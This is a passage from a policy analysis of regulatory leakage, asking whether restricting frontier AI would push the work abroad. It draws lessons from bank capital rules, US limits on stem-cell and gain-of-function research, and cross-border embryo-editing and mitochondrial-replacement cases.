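The tighter requirements therefore kept about two-thirds of their effect. Total leakage was probably somewhat higher, because companies could also borrow from banks abroad or sell bonds. Aiyar and colleagues expect that branches were the main channel, because most business lending depends on knowing the borrower.

None of the lending by these branches had to leave London. Some of it replaced loans by other banks, and the branches that made it already had offices and staff there. But Aiyar and colleagues also did preliminary work on groups that owned both a British subsidiary and a British branch. They found that these groups moved loans from the subsidiary to the branch when the subsidiary's requirement changed, and that this effect was larger than the response of unrelated branches.

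Evidence from many countries shows a similar pull, though less precisely. Houston and colleagues tracked how much banks from 26 countries lent and invested in 120 others between 1996 and 2007. These holdings grew by 2.9 per cent a year on average. Other things being equal, they grew about 2.25 percentage points a year faster in the country with the loosest limits on banks' activities than in the one with the tightest. Banks from strict countries were also more likely to open branches or subsidiaries in lenient ones.

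Lax rules alone did not attract much money. They attracted considerably more when the host was a rich country with secure property rights and good protection for lenders, so banks looking for lighter rules still wanted courts that would enforce their contracts. The data are an imperfect test of arbitrage because they combine loans made by foreign offices with loans made directly from a bank's head office, which usually remain subject to home rules even if the borrower is abroad.

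Leakage does more harm if the activity is riskier where it reappears, which is the factor h in the break-even formula. Ongena, Popov and Udell, in *When the cat's away the mice will play*, looked for this effect in lending by 155 banks to 9,613 firms in 16 countries. Banks that faced tighter limits on their activities at home had lower lending standards abroad. So did banks that faced higher capital requirements at home, though this association was weaker. Both associations were stronger where home supervision was less efficient. Popov (2012) warns in *Does regulation at home affect bank risk-taking abroad?*, a summary for the European Central Bank, that reducing banks' risk-taking in one market may simply push it into another.

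Banks also lent more carelessly abroad when competitors could easily enter their home market. This result does not fit that warning, because rules that allow easy entry are looser. Strictness at home therefore cannot be the whole explanation, and competition for profits may be part of it. The finding that supervision matters is more useful for AI, because it suggests that a home government can make relocated work less risky by watching the parent company closely.

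### How regulators regained reach

The main remedy was consolidated supervision, in which a bank's home supervisor examines the whole group's business, wherever it is booked. Central banks from the leading economies set up the Basel Committee at the end of 1974, after the failure of the German bank Herstatt caused losses abroad, and the committee agreed on this approach in 1983. If a bank holds $100 million of company loans at home and another $100 million in a Cayman subsidiary, its home supervisor applies the 8 per cent rule to all $200 million.

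Countries could ignore the agreement. The Bank of Credit and Commerce International divided its business between companies in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands, so no supervisor was responsible for the whole group. The bank collapsed in 1991 amid fraud. The committee responded in 1992 with minimum standards that let a country refuse entry to a bank that was not properly supervised at home. Access to large markets thus became a reason to accept consolidated supervision.

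Regulators later addressed two of the gaps described above. New American accounting rules in 2010 forced banks to bring many of their conduits back onto their balance sheets. Basel III, the agreement that followed the financial crisis, addressed foreign branches through reciprocity. If Britain adds a temporary capital requirement of up to 2.5 per cent for loans to British borrowers, other countries' supervisors apply it to their own banks' British loans, including loans made by their London branches. Aiyar and colleagues expected reciprocity to eliminate the branch leakage they had measured, but it covers only this type of requirement.

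The United States took a more unilateral approach to taxpayers who hid money in foreign accounts. The Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA) of 2010 requires foreign banks to identify accounts belonging to Americans and report them to the American tax authority. If a bank refuses, whoever pays it certain American income must withhold 30 per cent. A bank that refused and earned $10 million a year in interest on American bonds would lose $3 million of it. Most banks could not afford to give up American investments, and more than 100 governments made agreements with the United States to put the law into effect.

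FATCA removed the secrecy that had made foreign accounts useful for evading tax, but it did not prohibit the accounts or bring the money back to the United States. It relied on foreign banks' need for American assets and payments. American financial sanctions get their force from the same need, and sanctions against AI companies might too.

### What remains outside bank regulation

The Financial Stability Board (2025), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, put the assets of non-bank financial companies at $256.8 trillion in 2024, or 51 per cent of all financial assets. These assets grew by 9.4 per cent that year, while banks' assets grew by 4.7 per cent.

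These figures greatly overstate how much activity has escaped regulation. They include pension funds and insurers, which have rules of their own, and rising share prices accounted for most of the growth in equity funds. The board's *Global Monitoring Report on Nonbank Financial Intermediation 2025* also gives a narrower measure of $76.3 trillion, about 15 per cent of all financial assets, for companies whose lending or investing could create bank-like risks or undermine bank rules. Even this figure may overstate the danger, because it does not account for the safeguards these companies already have. More than three-quarters of the $76.3 trillion is in investment funds and similar vehicles from which investors might suddenly withdraw their money.

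Private credit, in which non-banks lend directly to companies, is a smaller but clearer case of displacement. In May 2026 the board valued it at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion and attributed its growth partly to tighter bank regulation, according to The Standard's *Watchdog flags risks in banks' growing private credit ties*. An industry association estimates $3.5 trillion. The estimates differ partly because regulators have no standard definition of private credit and collect little data on it.

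The Business Times' *Global watchdog FSB unveils action plan on private-credit risks* (2026) reported that gaps in the data had hampered the Financial Stability Board's study, which ended without policy recommendations. Banks have lent or promised to lend between $270 billion and $500 billion to private-credit companies, so some of the risk that left the banks could return to them.

### Money, chips and definitions

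An AI laboratory could not move as easily as a dollar deposit. The London bank that took the exporter's money needed only a ledger and an account in New York. A foreign data centre would need a very large number of idle chips to take on a frontier training run, and building more would take years. The British leakage rate of a third therefore cannot simply carry over to AI. It came from a market where 173 branches were already lending and could quickly lend more.

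AI companies can change the legal form of their work without building a new data centre, so in this respect AI is much more like banking. The Sanders and Casar bill would apply to systems that take at least 10²⁵ operations to train. A company could stay below that threshold by training three specialised models with 8 × 10²⁴ operations each, although together they would use 2.4 × 10²⁵. A laboratory could also describe automated research as routine software testing, or have a separate company run the experiments it was barred from running, much as banks used conduits.

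Legislators could copy consolidated supervision by adding up the computing of every company under common control. They could also make a laboratory responsible for work that it finances or promises to support. Both measures would require records of smaller training runs, which an authority would not have if companies had to report only large ones. Regulators have the same difficulty with private credit.

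Relabelling can also have greater drawbacks in AI than in banking. A loan earns the same interest in a conduit as on a bank's own books, but three small models are probably less capable than one large model trained with the same total computing. A threshold could therefore slow research even if companies arranged their work to stay below it. Amodei's proposed waiting period would be easier to avoid, because it applies only to a model that is markedly more capable than earlier ones, and a company could introduce its improvements in many small steps. An authority could prevent most of this by comparing each new model with the company's best model from a year earlier.

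## Limits on stem-cell and gain-of-function research

Twice this century the United States has restricted a field of biology on moral or safety grounds, and both times people have claimed that this drove the work abroad. In 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal money for research on human embryonic stem cells. In 2014 the Obama administration paused federal money for gain-of-function research, which may make a pathogen more transmissible or virulent.

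Both measures restricted only federal funding. A scientist who lost a federal grant could legally continue with money from a company, a donor, a state government or a foreign partner, often in the same building. If few biologists left the country, one reason may be that they could avoid the restriction without leaving. The Sanders and Casar bill, by contrast, would bind an AI laboratory regardless of who funded its work.

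### The 2001 stem-cell policy

Embryonic stem cells can develop into any type of cell in the body. Scientists first isolated them from human embryos in 1998 and hoped to use them to treat diseases such as Parkinson's. Extracting the cells normally destroys the embryo. Congress had barred federal funding for research that destroys embryos since 1996, so a biotechnology company, Geron, paid for the 1998 work.

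On 9 August 2001 Bush announced that federal grants could support research on existing stem-cell lines, but not the creation or study of new ones. A line is a population of cells that keeps renewing itself in the laboratory. He said that more than 60 lines would qualify. Five years later only 21 did, and their quality was declining with age (Levine 2006, *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research*).

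The policy put no limit on private or state money. Scientists who used both federal money and unapproved lines had to run two separate laboratories, as some Harvard researchers did. Furman, Murray and Stern report in *Growing Stem Cells* (2012) that the federal government spent about $24 million on human embryonic stem cells in 2005, and estimate that private funding roughly matched public funding in the years after the announcement. President Obama reversed the policy in March 2009, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, approved the first new lines that December.

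### How American output changed

Early figures suggested that the United States was falling behind in human embryonic stem-cell research. Owen-Smith and McCormick (2006), in *An international gap in human ES cell research*, found 132 articles from November 1998 to the end of 2004 that used or produced the cells. From 2002 onwards, foreign teams published significantly more of them than American teams did. Of the 108 later articles whose journals they compared, 53 came from foreign teams, 32 from American teams and 23 from international collaborations.

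However, only 19 of the 132 articles involved lines that federal grants could not support. Most foreign teams were therefore using lines that Americans could have studied with federal money, so the restriction on newer lines cannot by itself explain the gap. American institutions were also still entering the field, making up 32 of the 74 institutions that published their first such article in 2003 or 2004.

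A count of articles cannot show what would have happened without the policy. Furman and colleagues estimated this by comparing stem cells with RNA interference, a way of switching off genes that also emerged in 1998 and that the policy did not affect. They took 16 core articles on human embryonic stem cells and 51 on RNA interference, and tracked how often American and foreign scientists cited each group in later papers. In simplified form, the comparison is:

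relative output = (US ÷ foreign papers on stem cells) ÷ (US ÷ foreign papers on RNA interference)

If American scientists published 120 papers on RNA interference for every 100 foreign ones, but only 48 on stem cells, their relative output in stem cells would be 0.48 ÷ 1.2 = 0.4, or 60 per cent below the level expected from RNA interference, the comparison field. The full model also adjusts for the year, the age of each core article and how much attention it attracts.

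| Period or group | Estimated shortfall in American output |
|---|---|
| 2001 | 51% |
| 2002–2003 | 59% |
| 2004–2007 | 29% |
| 25 leading universities, average after the policy | about 33% |
| Other American institutions, average after the policy | about 46% |

The shortfall was largest in 2003 and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero by 2007. The leading universities recovered almost completely, probably because they could raise private money. Harvard opened a stem-cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. Institutions that depended more on federal grants recovered only partly.

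Foreign collaboration also softened the policy's effect. Papers with only American authors declined most. Papers by Americans with foreign co-authors declined in 2001, but the policy had no measurable effect on them after that. A partner in a permissive country could do the work that federal money could not support while the American scientist did the rest at home, so some of the restricted work may have moved abroad even though the scientists stayed.

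Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, studied 1,847 articles published up to 2010 and reached the more reassuring conclusion that the policy had no significant effect on the total amount of American research in the field. The American share was 34 per cent, the same as in RNA interference and slightly higher than in other stem-cell research.

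The two results conflict less than they appear to. Furman and colleagues found the largest shortfall in the early years, when the field was tiny, so those years hardly affect a total for the whole decade. Vakili and colleagues also counted an article with authors in several countries in full for each country, and almost 30 per cent of American articles had foreign co-authors. If some of the laboratory work for those articles took place abroad, the 34 per cent figure overstates how much of the research stayed in the United States.

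The policy probably had its largest effect on the work it targeted most directly, the creation of new stem-cell lines. An earlier analysis by Moon and Cho, cited by Vakili and colleagues, found that Americans lost ground in this work while permissive countries gained. Such work accounted for less than a tenth of publications in the field, which helps explain why the loss barely affects the total.

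### Scientists who moved

The best-known scientist to leave was Roger Pedersen, who moved from the University of California at San Francisco to Cambridge in 2001. Britain had just extended its licensing system for embryo research to cover stem cells, and it later set up a national stem-cell bank. Pedersen decided to go before Bush announced his policy, but he cited political uncertainty that threatened his research. His move therefore supports the idea that the prospect of a restriction can drive people away, though it is only one case.

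Singapore recruited more aggressively. Its government opened a large research campus, Biopolis, in 2003 and offered foreign scientists generous long-term funding. Alan Colman, who had helped clone Dolly the sheep, came from Scotland in 2002 to work on stem cells. Neal Copeland and Nancy Jenkins, a married couple, left the US National Cancer Institute for Singapore in 2006 but returned to the United States in 2011 to work in Houston. Edison Liu, who had left the same institute in 2001 to run Singapore's genome institute, returned to the United States around the same time to lead the Jackson Laboratory in Maine.

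These moves are stronger evidence that Singapore's money attracted scientists than that Bush's policy drove them away. Colman did not come from the United States, and Liu accepted his post before the policy existed. Copeland and Jenkins mainly studied cancer genes in mice, so limits on human embryonic stem cell research were at most part of their reason for leaving. Singapore did come to specialise in human embryonic stem cells, producing 4 per cent of the world's articles on them but only 1 per cent of those in the two comparison fields.

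Levine surveyed scientists more systematically in late 2005 and early 2006. Of the laboratory heads working on stem cells, 34 per cent said they were likely to leave their institution within three or four years, compared with 21 per cent of those in less controversial fields. Stem-cell scientists in American states with their own restrictions on the research rated their chance of leaving about one point higher on a ten-point scale, after allowing for other differences.

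Levine also asked about job offers, and California Stem Cell Report's *Hard Data* (2006) quotes the results. Heads of stem-cell laboratories were 1.6 times as likely as their peers to have received an offer in the previous year, and 5.3 times as likely to have received one from abroad. But foreign institutions may have wanted these scientists because the field was new and exciting, regardless of US policy. An offer also doesn't show that a scientist moved. When Levine asked what would matter most in a decision to relocate, 37 per cent of laboratory heads chose the strength of the collaborator network, and only 15 per cent chose state funding for stem-cell research.

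Personal ties also affect where a scientist might go. *Science policy and the geographic preferences of stem cell scientists* found that permissive policies helped predict which countries stem-cell scientists preferred. But China's appeal was largely limited to members of the Chinese diaspora and extended to other biomedical fields, so its stem-cell rules were probably not the main attraction.

Scientists moved abroad less than their stated plans suggested. The addresses on publications from 1998 to 2008 show one jump in moves abroad by human embryonic stem-cell researchers, in 2003. The jump soon reversed and was too small to be statistically significant compared with moves by life scientists in general.

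### California's alternative to leaving the country

In November 2004 Californians voted to borrow $3 billion for stem-cell research over ten years. That came to about $300 million a year, more than 12 times what the federal government spent on human embryonic stem cells in 2005, although California's money could also support other stem-cell research. Lawsuits delayed the bonds, and the state did not award its first grants until April 2006.

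The vote seems to have attracted scientists to California before much of the money arrived. In Levine's survey, 34 per cent of the job offers that stem-cell scientists reported came from California, compared with 11 per cent for other biomedical researchers. Among human embryonic stem-cell researchers outside California who moved to a new city, about 5 per cent went to California in 2003 and 12 per cent in 2006. The share then fell back to about 7 per cent, which was normal for life scientists. Moves abroad fell as moves to California rose, which suggests that some scientists who might have emigrated went to California instead.

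Other states followed, and research became more concentrated in those that paid for it. By 2010 California accounted for 30 per cent of American publications in the field. But the recovery that Furman and colleagues found began in 2004, and no state distributed research grants until December 2005, so state money cannot explain how it started. Private donors and foreign partners are more likely explanations for those first years.

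*Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune*, an opinion article in The Scientist, argued that Bush's policy had increased funding worldwide by prompting state governments, industry and philanthropists to act. If so, the restriction partly defeated its own purpose without causing many scientists to leave. A federal ban on a type of AI research would leave no such alternative, because California could not license the banned research.

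### The gain-of-function pause

On 17 October 2014 the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments that officials could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible among mammals through the air. It also asked scientists already funded for such work to stop voluntarily. The government wanted time to review the risks after a series of accidents at federal laboratories and a long dispute over influenza experiments.

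The pause initially affected 21 NIH projects. NIH later let ten continue, five on influenza and five on MERS, partly because they could help with vaccines or treatments. That left 11 on hold, a very small sample for detecting any movement abroad.

NIH lifted the pause on 19 December 2017, when its parent department adopted a new review process. Before NIH could fund work likely to create an enhanced pathogen with pandemic potential, a panel from across the department had to weigh the benefits and risks. Like the pause, the process applied only to federally funded research.

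### Whether the pause pushed work to Wuhan

Some critics of NIH say that it responded to the pause by outsourcing forbidden experiments to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. The documented part is that EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit, received an NIH grant to study bat coronaviruses and passed about $600,000 of it to the Wuhan institute over five years.

But the grant began in June 2014, more than four months before the pause, and the Wuhan institute was a partner from the start. A separate American programme for finding new viruses, PREDICT, had started working with the institute several years earlier. The pause cannot have caused these arrangements, though it could in principle have changed what the partners did under them.

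Moving the work to Wuhan would not have avoided the pause, which applied to US government funding wherever the research took place. A covered experiment under the EcoHealth grant would have been as ineligible there as in North Carolina. To proceed, the partners needed either other funding or a ruling that the experiments fell outside the pause's definition of covered research.

In May 2016 NIH staff told EcoHealth that some of its planned work might fall under the funding pause on gain-of-function research. EcoHealth disagreed, and in July NIH agreed that the pause didn't cover the work, on condition that the researchers stop and report at once if an altered virus grew much better than expected. In October 2021 NIH told Congress that mice infected with one altered virus had become sicker than mice infected with the original, and that EcoHealth had not reported this promptly. EcoHealth disputed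 the claim about reporting.

Whether this was gain-of-function research depends on the definition. NIH says the experiment did not meet the official definition, which was based on what officials could reasonably expect beforehand. Many critics use the term for any experiment that gives a virus a new or stronger ability. Lawrence Tabak, then NIH's principal deputy director, told a House subcommittee in 2024 that NIH had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan in the generic sense but not the regulatory one.

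If the critics are right about the experiment, a regulator applied its definition too narrowly. The case resembles the banks' use of conduits. It does not show that research moved from the United States to China.

No public evidence establishes that the American pause moved research to China. Showing this would require finding a halted American project that restarted in China, a scientist who went there because of the pause, or a rise in Chinese work beyond what would have happened anyway. China was already expanding this kind of research before the pause. It had approved a maximum-security laboratory in Wuhan in 2003 and finished building it in early 2015, so growth during the pause largely reflects earlier decisions.

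The case shows that a funder may have little control over work abroad. NIH asked for the Wuhan institute's laboratory records through EcoHealth and never received them, and in 2023 the US government barred the institute from federal funding for ten years. Such weak oversight would raise the risk of any work that moved abroad, relative to the same work done at home. The origin of COVID-19 is a separate question that cannot be settled from the timing of American grants.

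### The 2025 executive order

President Trump's order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 5 May 2025) directs federal agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research in "countries of concern", such as China, and in countries whose oversight does not meet American standards. It also ends funding in those countries for other life-science research that could threaten public health or national security. Within the United States, it suspends federally funded dangerous gain-of-function research until a new policy is in place.

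The order goes further than the 2014 pause in two ways. Its definition covers research that achieves a dangerous result as well as research that seeks one, so an unexpected finding such as the one in Wuhan could count. It also requires all recipients of federal life-science grants to certify that they do not take part in or fund non-compliant dangerous research abroad, even with private money. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current grants and become ineligible for new ones for up to five years. Under Bush's policy, by contrast, an American university could use private money to join a foreign project on new stem-cell lines without putting its other grants at risk.

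Implementation has been slow. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes that the order came one day before a stricter policy from 2024 was due to take effect, and gave officials 120 days to revise or replace that policy. They missed the deadline. That September, Reason (2025) reported signs that NIH was still funding risky virology.

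The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came more than ten months late. Officials approved it on 20 July and, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), published it eight days later. The policy prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research at home and abroad, and sends borderline proposals to an independent review body. It also prohibits funding for life-science research in countries of concern. Officials had until November to list the foreign institutions and people covered by that rule, and agencies have until January 2027 to issue detailed guidance. The 2025 suspension continues until the agencies have issued that guidance and the review system exists.

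Privately funded research remains the main gap in the policy. Institutions that receive federal life-science grants must report dangerous research they conduct with other funding, but the government only "strongly encourages" those without federal money to adopt similar oversight. According to the policy, stopping all such research by American organisations would require a new law. The policy also does not restrict purely computational research unless a foreign entity of concern is involved, though Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the policy tells officials to monitor how biologists use AI.

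It is too early to measure what research the new policy has displaced. Cutting off American money will stop some projects abroad, but a Chinese laboratory that can replace a modest American grant with Chinese money may continue without American conditions. If laboratories abroad depended more heavily on American money, ending it could reduce their research, an effect called negative leakage.

### How much displacement researchers measured

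Nobody has calculated a leakage rate for either field. Furman and colleagues come closest for stem cells, because their model estimates changes in American and foreign output separately. Foreign research on human embryonic stem cells did not grow significantly faster than foreign research on RNA interference after 2001. (They describe this estimate as worldwide output, but because the model has a separate term for the United States, it effectively measures the change elsewhere.) If much of the lost American work had reappeared abroad, foreign output should have risen. With only 16 core articles, though, the model could have missed a moderate increase.

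Countries that restricted embryonic stem-cell research by law provide the stronger evidence that rules affect where research happens. Vakili and colleagues identify ten countries with tight constraints, including Germany, France and Italy. Together these countries produced 11 per cent of publications on human embryonic stem cells, compared with 28 per cent of publications on other stem-cell research and 25 per cent on RNA interference. More permissive countries did better in the restricted field than in the other two. The grouping involves some judgement, as Vakili and colleagues count Japan as constrained while Furman and colleagues count it as more permissive.

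These shares do not show that German or Italian scientists emigrated. Many may have stayed and worked on adult or animal stem cells, which their laws allowed, while scientists elsewhere expanded the field. Some foreign governments and researchers did see an opportunity to replace American research with their own. Interviewees in China, India and Brazil told the researcher Dominique McMahon that American reluctance gave them a chance to make their mark in regenerative medicine.

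The measured effects of the limits on stem-cell research were a temporary shortfall in American research, more work with foreign partners and some movement towards California. The large-scale emigration that people feared did not happen. There is no estimate of the effect for gain-of-function research, and the claim that the pause sent American work to Wuhan remains unsubstantiated.

The American stem-cell case is a poor guide to how AI companies would respond to a ban. Frontier laboratories get most of their money from investors and customers, so withholding federal grants would barely affect them, and a legal prohibition would rule out the private and state funding that kept many stem-cell scientists at home. Germany and Italy offer a closer parallel. The restricted research lagged there while permitted research in neighbouring fields held up, which suggests that an AI laboratory with valuable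 lawful work might also stay. The parallel is weaker for a ban covering most of a laboratory's work, because a biologist could change projects and keep a university salary.

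## Embryo editing and clinics in permissive jurisdictions

American stem-cell scientists could usually continue their work legally with other funding, but someone who wants to make a gene-edited baby can legally do so almost nowhere. In heritable genome editing, a scientist changes the DNA of an embryo that a woman then carries to birth, so any mistake can pass to the child's descendants. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* (Zou, Li and Tao, 2025) cites a 2020 survey of 96 countries in which none allowed this and 70 had clear policies against it. The work takes only a few skilled people and a fertility laboratory, so it is a good test of what happens when nearly everyone forbids an activity that is cheap to move and easy to hide.

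### The gene-edited babies of 2018

On 25 November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, announced on YouTube that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. A third child followed. Dr He had used CRISPR-Cas9, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen point, to try to disable a gene that helps HIV infect cells. The fathers had HIV and the mothers did not. *Making sense of it all* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2021) points out that washing the father's sperm already prevents transmission to the child, and that Dr He's team did this too. Neither twin got the exact genetic change he wanted.

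China's 2003 guidelines ruled out implanting a genetically modified embryo, but they were not legally binding and set no specific penalty. Another regulation barred people with HIV from fertility treatment. Investigators in Guangdong province found that Dr He had forged ethics-review papers and sent healthy people to take blood tests in the couples' place. His consent form called the project "AIDS vaccine research". According to *Inherited regulation for advanced ARTs* (Johnson and Bowman, 2022), most reports suggest that even the doctors did not know that the embryos they transferred had been edited.

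He was less secretive with scientists abroad. He had earned his doctorate at Rice University in Texas and then worked at Stanford, and the investigators said his team included foreign personnel. *The Untold Story of the 'Circle of Trust'* (Cohen, 2019) reports that a publicist he hired later listed about five dozen outsiders who knew or suspected what he was doing. Some reacted warmly and others objected, but nobody went public. Chen and colleagues argue that publicity would almost certainly have stopped the experiment, because it did so once it came, and that the outsiders had no obvious body to report him to.

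Dr He's case mainly shows that China failed to enforce its own rules. He ran the project himself in the city where he already worked, and nobody has shown that a foreign laboratory sent it there. He also had to deceive Chinese officials and doctors at every stage, which would not have been necessary in a permissive jurisdiction. Some critics call the case "ethical dumping", which means taking an experiment that strict countries would block to one with laxer rules. The term partly fits, because China's rules were weak and Dr He had learned much of his science in the United States.

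In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, then about $430,000. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. The charge was practising medicine without a licence, apparently because no other criminal provision fitted, so a licensed doctor who did the same thing might have avoided prosecution. China closed that gap a year later by making it a crime to implant an edited or cloned embryo, punishable by up to seven years in prison in serious cases. It also widened ethics review in 2023. National guidelines issued in July 2024 bar any clinical research on heritable editing for now, though Zou and colleagues find the guidelines more supportive of innovation in overall tone than earlier policy.

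### Mitochondrial replacement abroad

Mitochondrial replacement, a related fertility technique, did cross borders. Mitochondria produce a cell's energy and carry a little DNA of their own, which a child inherits from its mother. If that DNA is faulty, the child can become seriously ill. The technique combines the parents' main DNA with a donor's healthy mitochondria.

In September 2016 news broke of the first baby born this way to avoid such a disease. John Zhang, who runs a New York fertility clinic with a branch in Guadalajara, had treated a Jordanian couple who had lost two children. His team modified the eggs in New York, shipped the resulting embryos to Mexico and transferred one to the mother there. A member of the team said that Mexico had "no rules". Two legal scholars cited by Johnson and Bowman disagree. They say Mexican health-research law might well have prohibited the procedure,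 but could not be applied to a modification made in New York.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had jurisdiction in Zhang's case. In a letter to him, the FDA (2017) explained that it treats a modified embryo as a drug and a biological product, and that he had exported one without meeting the conditions. By then he could not have applied to run a trial either, because Congress has barred the agency since December 2015 from accepting applications involving heritable changes to embryos. Zhang's company had promised in 2016 not to use the technique in the United States again for procedures abroad without authorisation, but the FDA objected that the company was still advertising it to patients. The agency asked what he would do to correct the violation but imposed no penalty, and Johnson and Bowman found no further action.

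The bioethicist Leigh Turner told Gizmodo that Zhang's company could now continue only through "regulatory arbitrage", by relocating entirely to another country. Zhang's team instead formed a joint venture with a clinic in Kyiv, where a local doctor had already produced a baby with a version of the technique. The venture charged Ukrainians about $8,000 and foreigners about $15,000. Spain required a favourable report from a national commission and then approval from health authorities, so the Spanish company Embryotools supported a trial in Athens and planned to seek Spanish approval once it had results.

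Both are clear cases of research moving to places with looser rules. The host countries still had rules, though. Greece's fertility regulator approved the Athens trial, which enrolled 25 people, and the Kyiv clinic says Ukraine's health ministry authorised its own. Hosts can also tighten their rules. When Zhang's team reported a pregnancy from an earlier version of the technique in China in 2003, the health ministry quickly prohibited it.

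### Patients who travel

Patients travel abroad for many unapproved treatments. A doctor in a permissive country can treat them without any researcher having left a stricter country, so a busy clinic is poor evidence of research flight. Chen and colleagues describe a growing trade in stem-cell treatments for travellers to China, where local officials often ignored unproven therapies and military hospitals escaped even the ordinary controls.

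A scandal over a different treatment showed that a government can act quickly when it wants to. In 2016 a 21-year-old student, Wei Zexi, died after paying more than 200,000 yuan (about $29,000) for an experimental cancer therapy at a Beijing police hospital. The Chinese government immediately suspended all unapproved clinical uses of the riskiest class of medical technology. The death of a domestic patient probably did more to prompt the suspension than any number of foreign customers could have.

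Próspera, a privately run zone on the Honduran island of Roatán, invites companies to choose which country's regulations they will follow, or to propose their own. Minicircle, an American start-up, has used the zone to test a gene therapy meant to build muscle, without going through the FDA. A small biotechnology company can therefore find a willing host, but the host may not be dependable. In 2024 Honduras's Supreme Court ruled that zones of this kind were unconstitutional. A company that needs only a few doctors and basic equipment can take that risk more easily than an AI company that has to build a power station first.

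### Companies that want to edit embryos

Three American start-ups emerged in 2025 with plans to edit embryos: Bootstrap Bio in California, Manhattan Genomics in New York and Preventive in San Francisco. That October none of them had significant staff or facilities, according to an MIT Technology Review article reposted by cybertechmag (2025). Two have since closed, neither on a regulator's orders. They closed because of money problems and internal conflict, according to a report carried by the Center for Genetics and Society, a group critical of the field.

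Cathy Tie, a co-founder of Manhattan Genomics, went on to start Origin Genomics. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) describes the company's New York laboratory, where scientists test gene editors on stem cells from donated embryos. The law permits this as long as nobody tries to start a pregnancy. Tie hopes her data will persuade Congress to lift its ban and will win over regulators in other countries.

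Preventive comes closest to what the relocation objection predicts. Katherine Long, a journalist who investigated the company, told KQED that it was exploring other places to do its research, possibly the United Arab Emirates, where she said embryo editing was legal. That seems to conflict with the survey's finding that no country allowed heritable editing, unless she meant laboratory work or the law has changed. Bootstrap Bio looked abroad too. WIRED's *Designer Baby Companies Are in Turmoil* reports that an investor flew its founder to Honduras in 2024, but the trip alone doesn't show that the company set up a laboratory there.

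So far the companies have had little reason to leave the United States, because American law lets them do the early research with private money. They would need to go abroad only for the last step, the pregnancy. R. Alta Charo, a bioethicist, told NPR that she fears "genome-editing tourism", in which clinics overseas offer that step to paying customers.

Scientific bodies have taken different positions on heritable editing. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research moved it from its "prohibited" category to "currently not permitted". In May 2025 the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy and two other organisations called for a ten-year moratorium. Fyodor Urnov, who studies gene editing at Berkeley, told NPR that he doubts the companies are honest about their aims and thinks their real business is improving babies. Tie denies this.

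### The difference in scale

Origin keeps its embryos in a metal tank that looks like a large thermos. Tie showed NPR four tubes that can together hold up to 40 embryos. A courier could carry a whole research programme's material across a border, whereas a frontier AI company would have to move or replace an enormous number of chips.

| | Embryo work | Frontier AI training |
|---|---|---|
| People | Three defendants in the Shenzhen case, plus clinic staff who apparently did not know | Hundreds or thousands of employees |
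| Equipment | A fertility laboratory and gene-editing materials | Data centres, chips and a large power supply |
| Money | $8,000 to $15,000 per patient for mitochondrial replacement in Kyiv | More than $100 million for each model covered by California's vetoed bill |
| What a host must provide | A clinic and a regulator that agrees or fails to notice | Electricity, buildings and continued access to chips |

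*Lessons Learned From Failures and Success Stories of HIV Breakthroughs* puts the fertility treatment, care and allowances Dr He offered parents at $40,000. If each of the eight couples he recruited had received that much, the total would have been $320,000. The cost threshold in the California bill was more than 300 times as high. The $320,000 excludes salaries and laboratory costs, but even ten times that total would be small by the standards of frontier AI.

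The cases therefore support only the claim that when a few people can do restricted work with ordinary equipment, some of them will find a host country or manage without one. Practitioners of mitochondrial replacement found hosts in Mexico, Greece and Ukraine within a few years. The cases are very weak evidence about whether a country would, or could, host a frontier training run, because a run that needs a large construction project gives the home and host governments time to notice it and decide whether to allow it.

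Some AI work is small-scale, though. The Sanders and Casar bill would ban modifying or fine-tuning a very large model as well as training one. Fine-tuning adjusts an existing model and can take a tiny fraction of the computing used to train it. If the weights are freely available, a small team could do it on rented chips almost anywhere. The embryo cases suggest that modifying and fine-tuning models would be much more likely to move abroad than training them.

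### Whether condemnation held scientists back

No gene-edited babies are publicly known besides Dr He's three. *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* reports that more than 100 Chinese scientists denounced him within about a day. Such disapproval may have kept others from following him.

An experiment that was successfully kept secret would leave the same public record as no experiment. Dozens of people kept quiet about the 2018 births, which became public while Dr He was preparing to present them himself. Suppose, for illustration, that any secret project has a 50 per cent chance of becoming public within a few years. The chance that all stayed hidden would be about 3 per cent if there had been five projects, and 50 per cent if there had been only one. The lack of known cases is thus good evidence against a thriving underground trade, but weak evidence against one more secret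 experiment like Dr He's.

Scientists may also have held back because the law forbids the work in most countries, and because the original form of CRISPR can cause large unintended changes in an embryo, possibly including the loss of a whole chromosome. Well after the outcry over Dr He, the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov openly supported editing embryos to prevent inherited deafness. Zou and colleagues say he has not gone ahead because the Russian authorities have not approved it. In his case, the need for permission seems to have mattered more than other scientists' opinion.

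Mitochondrial replacement is a rough comparison because it needs similar skills but has met less opposition. Johnson and Bowman's figures add up to at least 15 children born through mitochondrial replacement in Mexico, Greece and Ukraine, compared with three born after gene editing. We would expect this gap if disapproval deterred people, but the law was also more permissive for mitochondrial replacement and the technique arguably less risky, so the comparison doesn't show how much each factor contributed.

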